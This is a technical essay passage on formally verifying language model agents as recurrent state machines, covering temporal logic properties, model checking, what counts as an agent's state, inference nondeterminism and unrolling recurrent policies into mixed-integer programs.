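# Verifying language model agents as recurrent state machines

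## Agents, policies and formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a system behaves in every run that its description allows. Computer scientists developed it for programs and circuits and later applied it to neural networks, including small ones that balance a pole or steer a simulated vehicle while keeping a memory of what they have observed. A language model agent is a newer kind of controller. It is a program in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, reads a task in plain text and carries it out by running commands, searching the web or editing files. Such an agent also carries a growing record of text from step to step, which raises the question of whether proofs about the small controllers extend to it.

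### The loop of agent and environment

An agent and its environment act on each other in turn. The agent observes part of the environment and acts, the action changes the environment, and the agent observes again. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, describe this closed loop with equations that, for a single agent, come to three lines:

oₜ = obs(xₜ)

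(aₜ, hₜ₊₁) = r(oₜ, hₜ)

xₜ₊₁ ∈ τ(xₜ, aₜ)

Here t is the step number, x is the state of the environment, o is what the agent observes of it, and a is the action. The third line uses "∈" (is one of) instead of an equals sign because τ returns a set of possible next states. The next state can depend on events such as wind or unexpected user input, and the equation assigns no probabilities to the possibilities.

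A policy is a rule that picks an agent's next action from what it has observed. The second line describes a recurrent policy. Without the time indices, it is r(o, h) = (a, h'). The policy takes an observation o and a hidden state h, and returns an action a and a new hidden state h', which it takes as input at the next step. In a recurrent neural network, the hidden state is a fixed-length list of numbers. For example, suppose a controller that balances a pole can sense the pole's angle but not how fast it is falling. If h holds the previous angle, the controller can estimate the speed from the change in angle. Without h, it would have to react to a given angle the same way every time.

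A proof about such a system has to follow x and h together, since the next step depends on both.

### How a language model takes part in the loop

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) defines the model as a function from a string of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for large language models, the computation at each position uses only that position and earlier ones. At the last position, the network produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

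The surrounding software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and has the network read the longer sequence to get the next one. This is autoregressive decoding. As Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, set out, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

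P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The x's are tokens, not environment states. If the model gives the first token probability 0.5 and the second token probability 0.2 given the first, the pair has probability 0.1. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

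A model's context is the sequence of tokens it reads before producing the next one, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can read at once. Most of an agent's context may come from sources other than the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program, called the harness, combines the instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

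In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model produces reasoning and a command to print the file. The harness runs the command and appends the reasoning, the command and the file's contents to the old prompt, which is therefore an exact prefix of the new one. An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times before it answers the user, which can exhaust the context window (output tokens count towards it too). Past a certain length, Codex therefore replaces the list of items in the prompt with a shorter list that represents the conversation so far. It also sends the whole list with every request instead of relying on a conversation stored on the server. Each model call therefore inherits information from earlier calls through the context. Files that the agent has edited also persist, which complicates the question of what the agent's state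 is.

### A statement about all runs

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) described verification in terms of sets. An execution is an infinite sequence of states; if the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every execution it can produce belongs to the set. Hosseini and colleagues apply the same idea to neural agents. The system satisfies a formula only if every path from every permitted starting state satisfies it, whichever transitions allowed by τ the environment takes.

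Testing covers only a sample of a system's possible executions. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra worked out how small that sample must be even for a simple circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of inputs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none, and that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the internal structure of the mechanism.

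Language models create a further gap because one input has many possible outputs. Spieker and colleagues examined a small transformer that plans manufacturing steps for machine parts. One version, trained on 15% of the data, got every sequence in the held-out test set right under greedy decoding. It still put more than 9% of its probability on outputs that greedy decoding never selects, and a deployment that samples will eventually produce them. Some of those outputs may be good plans, but the test score doesn't cover them.

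A proof needs an exact statement, and no such statement exists for many of the things people want from a neural network. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that anyone who could define mathematically when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network. Other requirements are easier to formalise, such as that a small change to an image should not entirely change its classification. For agents, the requirements that can be formalised mostly concern the order and timing of events.

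### Four kinds of property

Temporal logic is a notation for requirements of this sort. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators to "and", "or" and "not": G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". Some authors write □, ◇ and ○ for the first three. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, and a system satisfies the formula if all its runs do. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994, adds an operator P for the probability that a run has a given property.

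| Kind | In words | In temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The agent never accesses data while it is unauthenticated | G (¬auth → ¬access) |
| Liveness | The agent eventually finishes its task | F done |
| Time-bounded | The agent finishes its task within 10 steps | F≤10 done |
| Probability | The probability that the agent ever reaches an unsafe state is below 0.01 | P<0.01 [ F unsafe ] |

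The authentication rule comes from *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026). It is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because any run that breaks the rule does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can repair it. "Eventually finishes" is a liveness property. An agent that hasn't finished yet could still finish later, so no finite stretch of a run can refute the claim. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They also noted that proving safety requires an invariant, which is a condition that stays true at every step, while proving liveness requires a well-foundedness argument, for example a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall for ever.

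Adding a deadline to "eventually" makes it a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition. F≤10 done abbreviates a finite formula, which says that done holds now, or at the next step, and so on up to the tenth. If done has not held by the tenth step, nothing that happens later can satisfy the formula. The time-bounded version is also much easier to check, because a verifier only has to look ten steps ahead.

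Probabilities matter more for language models than for most recurrent policies. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so every finite sequence of tokens is a possible output unless the decoder discards unlikely tokens. Any harmful command that can be written in tokens then has some chance of appearing, and "the model never writes this command" is false, however small that chance is. A "never" property could still hold for the whole agent if the harness blocks the command. For the model alone, it makes more sense to ask how likely the bad event is. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this in a monitor for language model agents. It replaces the requirement that no run ever reaches an unsafe state with the query P=? [ G ¬unsafe ], which returns the probability that a run stays safe. In PRISM, a widely used verification tool, the form with "=?" returns a number, and a form such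 as P<0.01 returns true or false (*The P operator*, PRISM manual). A property can also combine a probability with a deadline. PRISM's teaching slides give the example send → P≥0.95 [ true U≤10 deliver ], which means that a message, once sent, has at least a 95% chance of arriving within 10 steps.

A requirement can be mistranslated into a formula, and a correct proof of that formula then gives false assurance. Dantas and colleagues cite results for nl2spec, a tool that uses language models to translate English into LTL. Its accuracy was 44.4% unaided and 86.11% with interactive help in resolving ambiguities.

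### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it proves every true property. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "proved" is complete.

Many practical verifiers trade completeness for speed by using an over-approximation, a set that contains everything the system can do and possibly some things it cannot. If this set contains nothing bad, the system can do nothing bad. If it does contain something bad, the check is inconclusive, because that may be one of the things the system cannot do.

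Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny recurrent network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and an output z that starts at 0 and feeds back into the next step:

y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

zₜ = max(0, y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁)

The task is to prove that z stays at or below 2. Bound propagation computes a guaranteed range for each quantity from the ranges of its inputs. It finds that y₁ is between 0 and 1 and y₂ is between 0 and 2, so y₁ − y₂ is at most 1 and z can grow by at most 1 per step. After two steps the bound is 2, which proves the property. After three steps the bound is 3, so the method returns "unknown", although z never leaves 0. The two y's depend on the same inputs and y₁ never exceeds y₂, but the separate ranges don't capture this relationship. An exact encoding as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables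 must be whole numbers, preserves the relationship and proves the three-step property, but takes much more computation.

### Model checking

Model checking decides by exhaustive analysis whether a formal model satisfies a formal property. In the simplest case, the model is a finite set of states, with transitions between them and labels for the facts that hold in each state. According to Dantas and colleagues, an agent's state might record task progress, memory and the tool calls so far, with labels such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded".

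To check an LTL formula, the standard algorithm first builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate it. It then combines the automaton with the model, so that the two move in step, and searches the combination for an accepting loop that the system can reach. Such a loop gives a counterexample, a run that violates the formula. If there is no such loop, the model satisfies the formula. The search takes time proportional to the size of the combination, which grows linearly with the model but can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

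Probabilistic properties can be checked on a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation before a risky step with probability 0.9 and goes straight ahead with probability 0.1. An unsafe state follows with probability 0.001 if it asks and 0.05 if it doesn't. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, which is below 0.01, so the property P<0.01 [ F unsafe ] holds. A probabilistic model checker does the same arithmetic over thousands or millions of states.

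### Decidability and cost

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always halts and answers every instance correctly. An algorithm can decide whether an automaton of the kind used for LTL accepts any run, and Bollig gives the running time as linear in the number of states and transitions. Hosseini and colleagues prove that checking time-bounded formulas is decidable for neural agents and environments that linear inequalities can describe, and that without a time bound the problem is undecidable in general. No verifier for the unbounded problem can therefore be sound, complete and certain to halt, but a method can still settle many individual cases and answer "unknown" on the rest.

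Decidable problems differ enormously in cost, and complexity theory sorts them into classes by the time or memory they need as the input grows:

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, where a gate may compute the majority of any number of inputs.
- L contains those that an algorithm can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, enough for a fixed number of counters.
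- P contains those solvable in polynomial time, the usual standard for "efficient".
- NP contains those where every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, as a filled-in Sudoku grid certifies that the puzzle has a solution.
- PSPACE contains those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.
- NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP in which the certificate may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time.
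- EXPSPACE contains those solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

Each class contains the ones above it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it efficiently, and complete for the class if it is also in the class. This sense of "complete" differs from the one that applies to verifiers. Whether P equals NP is still open, and Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity in June 2026 that there was no viable approach to the question. So nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lack a polynomial-time algorithm, although problems complete for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE provably lack one.

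A language model agent can be described by the equation r(o, h) = (a, h'), where o is the latest tool output, h is the context up to that point, a is the next tool call, and h' is the context with o and a appended. The fit is imperfect because a recurrent network's hidden state stays the same size throughout a run, while a context grows until the harness shortens it. A language model also usually samples its actions at random, whereas r is deterministic. These differences raise the question of whether proof techniques for recurrent policies still work when the context is used as h.

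## What counts as the state of a language model agent

Treating the context as the hidden state h is safe only if the context is the agent's state. A system's state is the information that, together with future inputs, determines its future behaviour, or the probabilities of its possible futures if it makes random choices. How the system reached that state doesn't matter. A chess position is almost a state, since two games with the same pieces on the same squares and the same player to move can usually continue in the same ways. But castling also depends on whether the king has moved, so a chess program has to store that too.

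A verifier that leaves out part of the state treats situations with different futures as the same, and its proofs may be wrong unless it allows for all of those futures. If it includes more than it needs, its proofs are still correct, but it has more states to cover. A language model agent's state could be defined as the context, the numbers a server caches while the model processes the context, the context together with the harness's files, or the meaning a reader takes from the text.

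### The context and the cache

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write autoregressive decoding as a recursion on the token sequence S, with M standing for one call to the model:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

The symbol ⊕ joins sequences end to end. M also involves random draws, which Levy and colleagues handle by counting the random seed as part of the call. Only S passes from one call to the next. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to the board in each interval, so anything the person will need later has to be on the board. The context is therefore a complete state for the model on its own.

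In practice, servers do keep something else between steps. In each layer of a transformer, every token position produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value. A later position compares a list of its own, the query, with all the earlier keys and then averages the values, with most weight on the positions whose keys match best. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change as the context grows, so servers store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes decoding with this cache as

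(hₜ, oₜ) = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where x is the incoming token, h the cache and o the network's final output vector. This is the form of a recurrent policy, with the cache as its hidden state.

The cache adds no information, though, because the tokens determine it, as *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows. For each token position, the residual stream is a vector that each layer receives, adds to and passes on. The model computes each key or value by normalising this vector and multiplying it by a fixed weight matrix, and it also rotates keys according to their position. In the paper's tests on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, generating 30 tokens without any cache gave the same tokens as generating them with it. In layers with full attention, the recomputed keys and values matched the cached ones bit for bit. The cache also takes far more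 space than the tokens that determine it. On Google's Gemma 3 4B it takes 136 kilobytes per token, while 17 bits are enough to identify one token out of 100,000.

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, got the opposite result on three other models running in 16-bit arithmetic. On a set of school maths problems, the models produced different token sequences with and without the cache in every case, even under greedy decoding. In 32-bit arithmetic no tokens changed. The differences arise because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the last digits of a sum, and that order differs with and without the cache. Qasim and colleagues' proof assumes that the order stays the same. A proof about the exact outputs of a deployed model therefore has to fix the order of operations, although a proof about the model as a mathematical function can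 ignore the cache.

### Files and other stored data

An agent can have the same context in two runs and still behave differently later, because a file it is about to read has different contents. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, define the state of an agent more widely for this reason:

S = (G, C, M, Tools, E)

G is the user's goal, C the conversation history, M the agent's memory and any retrieved documents, and Tools the set of tools currently available. E is the environment, including files, databases and the clock. For an agent that handles refund disputes, E contains the order database and the queue of waiting customers. The context is only the part of S that the harness passes to the model.

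In the closed-loop equations for agent and environment, the order database belongs to x and the context belongs to h. An agent's own notes could go in either. Suppose a coding agent writes "tests pass" to a notes file at step 5 and reads the file at step 50. A verifier that tracks the file can determine what the read will return. One that tracks only the context must over-approximate by allowing any file contents, so it can't prove properties that depend on the notes. A harness may also count retries or run a timer for each tool, and these numbers belong to the state even though the model never reads them.

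### The meaning of the text

Developers usually reason about an agent through what its context means. In *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs*, Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026) formalize this view by modeling an agent as an automaton that executes the meaning of its context. They represent its memory as all earlier inputs and outputs joined in order. They accept some loss of meaning in the model, which is reasonable for comparing agent designs. It is a problem for a proof, because the network computes from tokens, and two contexts that a reader would call equivalent can lead to different actions.

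Levy and colleagues have a small example in which the tokens are a complete state and the plain reading of them is wrong. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each one follows from all those before it:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

A function that takes the list so far and returns the next number can generate the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 with the list as its only state. If the function instead subtracts 10 from every number it takes in, computes the next one and adds 10 before returning it, the list becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The list still contains everything the function needs, and at the end the function subtracts 10 and returns 42, but someone who read the list literally would get every number wrong. Levy and colleagues also imagine a function that computes two numbers per call and writes down only the second, recalculating the missing ones each time, so the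 list can leave out some of the steps.

The example is artificial, but in the cited experiments, models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still gave accurate answers. A verifier can safely use the token sequence as a state. It can also check properties of tool calls, which a program can parse exactly. But a sentence in the context such as "I will not touch the database" does not guarantee what the model will do next.

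### A finite window makes a finite state machine

If the context is the state, we can count the states. A finite state machine has finite sets of states and input symbols, and fixed rules that give the next state and the output for each combination of state and input symbol. Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, states as a theorem, with a short proof, that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to such a machine, assuming that its output is deterministic.

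Under greedy decoding, a language model with a finite context window is a finite state machine whose state is the context. If the vocabulary contains T token types and the window holds K tokens, the states are all sequences of 1 to K tokens, and there are T + T² + … + T^K of them. The model's next token is a fixed function m(s) of the context s. Let u(s, w) be the context formed by appending a token w to s and deleting the oldest token if the result has more than K tokens. When the model generates a token, the context changes from s to u(s, m(s)). When a user or a tool supplies a token w, the context changes from s to u(s, w). The input symbols are the T token types plus a blank for steps on which nothing arrives from outside.

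The proof doesn't depend on how the network computes m, so it holds for any architecture with a finite window. It also implies that the machine, without outside input, must eventually return to an earlier context and then repeat the same cycle forever. The proof doesn't cover a harness with files. A disk of fixed size only adds states, but an agent with unlimited storage can be Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a general-purpose computer can.

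### How many states there are

In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) studied a toy model with two token types, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens. Each context of one to three tokens is a state, so there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. They trained the model on a sequence of 40 digits in which each digit depends on whether the sum of the previous three is even. They then prompted it with every context and recorded the 14-by-14 table of transition probabilities, which a model checker could analyse exhaustively.

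The count grows exponentially with the length of the window. With 100,000 token types and a window of 1,000,000 tokens, the full windows alone number

100,000^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000

and the shorter contexts add only about one part in 100,000. For GPT-3, a model from 2020 with a much shorter window, Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions at about 10^9,632, against 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text.

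Most of these sequences are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of plausible contexts at roughly T · b^(K−1), where b is the number of tokens that could sensibly come next at a typical point. If b were 10, the million-token window would still have about 10^1,000,004 plausible contexts. A verifier also cannot discard the gibberish sequences, since an attacker can feed them to an agent.

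Recurrent networks also have large state counts. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) note in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that a network with D units of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. Some of these states may be unreachable, so this is an upper limit on the number the network uses.

| System | Bits to specify a state | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model of Zekri and colleagues | 4 | 14 |
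| Recurrent controller, 16 units of 32 bits | 512 | up to about 10^154 |
| Recurrent network, 1,000 units of 16 bits | 16,000 | up to about 10^4,816 |
| Context of 1,000,000 tokens, 100,000 types | about 16.6 million | about 10^5,000,000 |

The million-token context is about 2 megabytes of data, as much as the hidden state of a recurrent network with a million 16-bit units. That is large for a controller, but even the 16-unit controller has far too many states to list one by one. Proofs about such controllers rely on regularities in how the network maps one state to the next. A huge number of states therefore doesn't by itself rule out verifying a language model, and how the states connect matters more.

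### Growing and rewritten contexts

A recurrent network overwrites its hidden state, so it can return to an earlier state, but a context that only grows can't, because every step makes it longer. Each context also has exactly one possible predecessor, which is the same context without its last token. The transition graph is therefore a tree that starts at the prompt and branches at every token. Once two runs differ, even by a comma, they can never reach the same state again.

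*Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes recurrent networks and transformers with one formula. An ordinary recurrent network carries a single vector as its state, while a multi-state recurrent network carries a matrix with g(t) rows at step t. Setting g(t) = 1 gives the ordinary network, and setting g(t) = t gives a transformer, whose matrix is the key-value cache with one row per token. With g(t) = min(t, k), the state is bounded, and once it has k rows the network must discard one for each new token. The paper's method, TOVA, discards the row with the lowest attention score. On models of about 7 billion parameters with 4,096 tokens of context, keeping an eighth of the rows was enough to predict the text of books almost as well as the full model, while answering questions about research papers needed half the rows.

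A property proved for the bounded network may fail for the full model, even if the two have similar scores. When Qasim and colleagues tested five discarding methods, including TOVA, only 5 to 28% of the output tokens matched the full model's.

A context can repeat once old text is removed. In Zekri and colleagues' construction, a full window drops its first token whenever a new one arrives. Contexts shorter than the window are transient, meaning the process leaves them and never returns, while full windows can recur. Deployed agents shorten their contexts in other ways. Like Codex, the service described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview* replaces old text with something shorter, in this case a summary written by Claude, the company's model. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a simpler option, which clears old tool results or reasoning before the prompt reaches the model. The prompt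 the model reads can then differ from the one the harness sends, so verification has to specify which of the two it tracks.

Suppose one run of a coding agent tries fix A and then fix B, another tries B and then A, and both summaries read "A and B failed". If the rest of the context and the files are also the same, the runs now share a state, so a verifier needs to check only once what can happen from there. An agent can also loop if it gets stuck, summarises its progress and starts again from an identical context. But runs that tried the same fixes may not share a state, because a model writes the summaries, usually with random sampling, and any difference in wording makes a different state.

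Outsiders can't always read the rewritten context. OpenAI's developer guide describes an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning forward and is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". *Compaction*, a page in the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool Inspect, likewise describes the output of such services as a provider-specific representation. The item may be a good state, like the shifted Catalan list, but an outside verifier can only store it and pass it back, and can't tell whether two different items encode the same content.

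### Sampling

Under greedy decoding each context has one successor, but with sampling it has many, each with a fixed probability, so the finite state machine becomes a Markov chain. Zekri and colleagues construct this chain for any model with a finite vocabulary and context window. The probability of moving from one context to another is the model's probability for the token that leads there, or zero if no single token does. The next step depends only on the current context, as a Markov chain requires, because that context is the model's only input.

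Zekri and colleagues also prove that the chain eventually settles into a single distribution over full windows, whatever the prompt. In the toy model this took about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, but at temperature 0.2 the chain had not settled after a million steps. The result matters little for an agent that stops when its task is done, since most agents will finish long before their instructions stop affecting the distribution.

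An agent that uses tools is a Markov chain only if the verifier assumes probabilities for its environment, because nobody knows the probability of every web page or user reply. The model's own randomness is easier to handle, because software draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose internal state determines all its later draws. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the output is deterministic once this state, the weights, the context, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment are fixed. Adding the generator's state to the agent's state therefore gives a finite state machine again.

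### Equal contexts, unequal outputs

The numerical environment is the hard part of that list. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, results "will not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Because of rounding, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the order of additions depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. Running the same batch twice gives identical results, but users can't control which other requests are in their batch. According to a forum summary of the post, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different completions, and all 1,000 were identical once the software kept the order of additions fixed.

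*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that changing the batch size altered the next token under greedy decoding 0.3 to 1.3% of the time across five open models. These small rates add up over a long output. At 0.5% per token, a 120-token answer has about a 45% chance of at least one change, if the steps are independent. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) found a similar rate in a small fine-tuned model, where 53.8% of answers to school maths problems differed between batch sizes of 1 and 32. The number and type of graphics processors also affect the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the problem most pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the chain of thought.

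The known remedies take extra time or memory. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens in 32,640 steps of 32-bit arithmetic, which takes roughly twice the memory and computation. Chu and colleagues keep the fast arithmetic and recompute only the steps at which the two highest scores are close. On Llama 3.1 8B, recomputing 18.56% of steps made every tested output reproducible. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried training a model to keep its top two scores apart. The share of differing answers fell from 53.8% to 38.1% and accuracy fell by 2.9 points, but the largest gap at which a token could still flip did not shrink. This kind of training therefore doesn't help with proofs, which have to cover the worst case.

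If a deployment doesn't fix the order of additions, a verifier can treat rounding as an outside factor it doesn't control. Suppose rounding moves each score by at most ε. Only a token scoring within 2ε of the top token can then overtake it, since the top score may fall by ε while the other rises by ε. A model of the agent that allows every token within 2ε of the top therefore covers every choice that rounding could produce. Most steps would still have a single successor. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, all 62 changes happened at the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart.

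The weak point is ε, because a proof needs a guaranteed bound on it and these studies provide only measurements. On one of Chu and colleagues' five models, about 10% of the changes involved a token from outside the top 50, which is hard to explain as a near-tie. Theorems about transformers with limited precision have a similar condition. Bergsträßer and colleagues state that theirs hold for a fixed order of evaluation, and that anyone who assumes a different order needs to recheck the proofs.

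### Models with a state of fixed size

Some language models have no growing cache. State-space models and linear-attention models compress everything so far into a fixed number of values, as recurrent networks do. Linear attention in its simplest form keeps a matrix S. For each new token it computes a key k, a value v and a query q, then updates the matrix and reads from it:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

yₜ = Sₜqₜ

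Here vₜkₜᵀ is the table of products of each entry of vₜ with each entry of kₜ, and y is the layer's output. S stays the same size however long the text becomes. Bergsträßer and colleagues extend their results on recurrent networks to state-space models. The limit of 2^(kD) states holds for any network that carries D numbers of k bits each from step to step.

The context is still a complete state for such a model, but it can distinguish histories that the model treats identically. A 128-by-128 matrix of 16-bit numbers has 262,144 bits and so at most about 10^78,913 values, while a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^80,000 contexts of 16,000 tokens. Some of those contexts must therefore lead to the same matrix, and a model that carried only this matrix would treat them identically from then on. Real models have many such matrices, so overlap is guaranteed only at greater context lengths.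 Because distinct histories can lead to the same state even though the text only grows, the transition graph is no longer a tree. In this respect these models are closer to recurrent policies than transformers are.

A model that mixes such layers with ordinary attention loses the advantage, because its attention layers still store a key and a value for every token. Replacing a transformer with a recurrent network can also require a much larger model. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that, for some transformers, any equivalent recurrent network or state-space model has at least exponential size. The harness can also make it necessary to include the text in the state again. If it deletes an old tool result and has the model reprocess the remaining text from scratch, the new matrix depends on that text and can't be computed from the old matrix alone.

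## Unrolling a recurrent policy over a fixed number of steps

Most neural network verifiers accept only feed-forward networks, in which values never return to an earlier layer. A recurrent policy isn't feed-forward, because the hidden state it produces at one step is an input to the next. But if a property covers a fixed number of steps, a verifier can unroll the network by replacing it with one copy per step. The unrolled network computes the same function as the original on sequences of that length. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) notes that engineers routinely unroll recurrent networks to train them.

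### One copy per step

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, give an example small enough to unroll by hand. The network reads one number x at each step and remembers one number h, which is also its output:

hₜ = max(0, xₜ + hₜ₋₁)

The memory starts at h₀ = 0. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, ·), replaces negative numbers with zero. On the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3, the network outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0.

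Suppose every input lies between −3 and 3, and we want to know whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. Unrolling gives five equations:

h₁ = max(0, x₁)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ + h₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ + h₂)

h₄ = max(0, x₄ + h₃)

h₅ = max(0, x₅ + h₄)

Together they form a feed-forward network with five inputs. Each h is at most 3 more than the one before it, so no output is above 15 and the answer is no.

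The copies share weights, but a verifier needs separate variables for each copy because a unit can take different values at different steps. Unrolling a network with n memory units over t steps therefore adds (t − 1)n nodes. For example, a controller with 16 memory units gains 112 nodes over eight steps. Jacoby and colleagues point out that sequences in real applications can run to hundreds of steps, which would make the network hundreds of times larger.

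### Adding the environment

In the example above, the inputs can take any values in their range. A policy's observations can't, because they depend on its earlier actions. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, dealt with this by putting the environment into the same set of constraints. To check that a condition C holds after k steps, their procedure does the following:

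1. It writes the permitted starting states as linear inequalities.
2. For each step, it adds constraints that link the environment's state to the observation, the observations so far to the action (through the unrolled network), and the state and action to the next state.
3. It adds the negation of C for the final state.
4. It asks a solver whether any values satisfy all the constraints at once.

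Any solution to the constraints is a run that violates the property, with the state and action given at every step. If there is no solution, the property holds for every run of that length, because the constraints describe all of them.

A deadline such as F≤10 done takes slightly more work to check. At each step, the procedure keeps only the runs in which the task isn't done yet and uses the solver to check whether any remain. If none remain, the property holds and the search can stop early. If some run is still unfinished at the tenth step, the property is false.

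Akintunde and colleagues tested the method on a policy with 16 hidden units that pushes a pendulum left or right to keep it upright. They asked whether the pendulum could lean more than a given angle to the left after a given number of steps. For three steps and a limit of π/70 radians (about 0.045), the solver found a violation. The pendulum started upright and at rest, the policy pushed it left three times, and it ended up leaning 0.046 radians to the left. Testing might have missed a violation this narrow, and a developer can use the trace to correct this specific failure by retraining.

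The result applies to the verifier's model of the pendulum. The true equations of motion are nonlinear, so Akintunde and colleagues replaced them with an approximation made of linear pieces. The user can make the approximation as close as they like by adding more pieces. A proof about the approximation holds for the true equations only if the constraints allow for the remaining error.

### Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable

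The solver receives a mixed-integer linear program, which can't contain ReLUs directly. A ReLU consists of two linear pieces, however, and a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 can select one of them. Let M be a constant at least as large as any size x can reach. Then y = max(0, x) holds exactly when some δ satisfies these four inequalities:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ Mδ

y ≤ x + M(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal x, and the first then requires x to be at least 0. If δ is 0, the first and third force y to be 0, and the second requires x to be at most 0. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) call this the "Big-M" method in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*. The method is exact, so a verifier that uses it is sound and complete for properties over a fixed number of steps.

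A solver typically starts by letting each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but allows false solutions. If this relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise the solver picks a δ, tries 0 and 1 separately, and repeats. At worst, each ReLU doubles the number of cases. Jacoby and colleagues cite a proof that the underlying problem is NP-complete, even for simple feed-forward ReLU networks with linear conditions on their inputs and outputs.

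### Fewer variables for the same network

The 2019 procedure encodes more copies of the network than necessary. The action at step n depends on all n observations so far, and the procedure computes it by unrolling the network again from the first step, which takes n copies. Eight steps therefore take 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies, although the hidden state from step 7 already contains all the information about the past that the policy uses at step 8.

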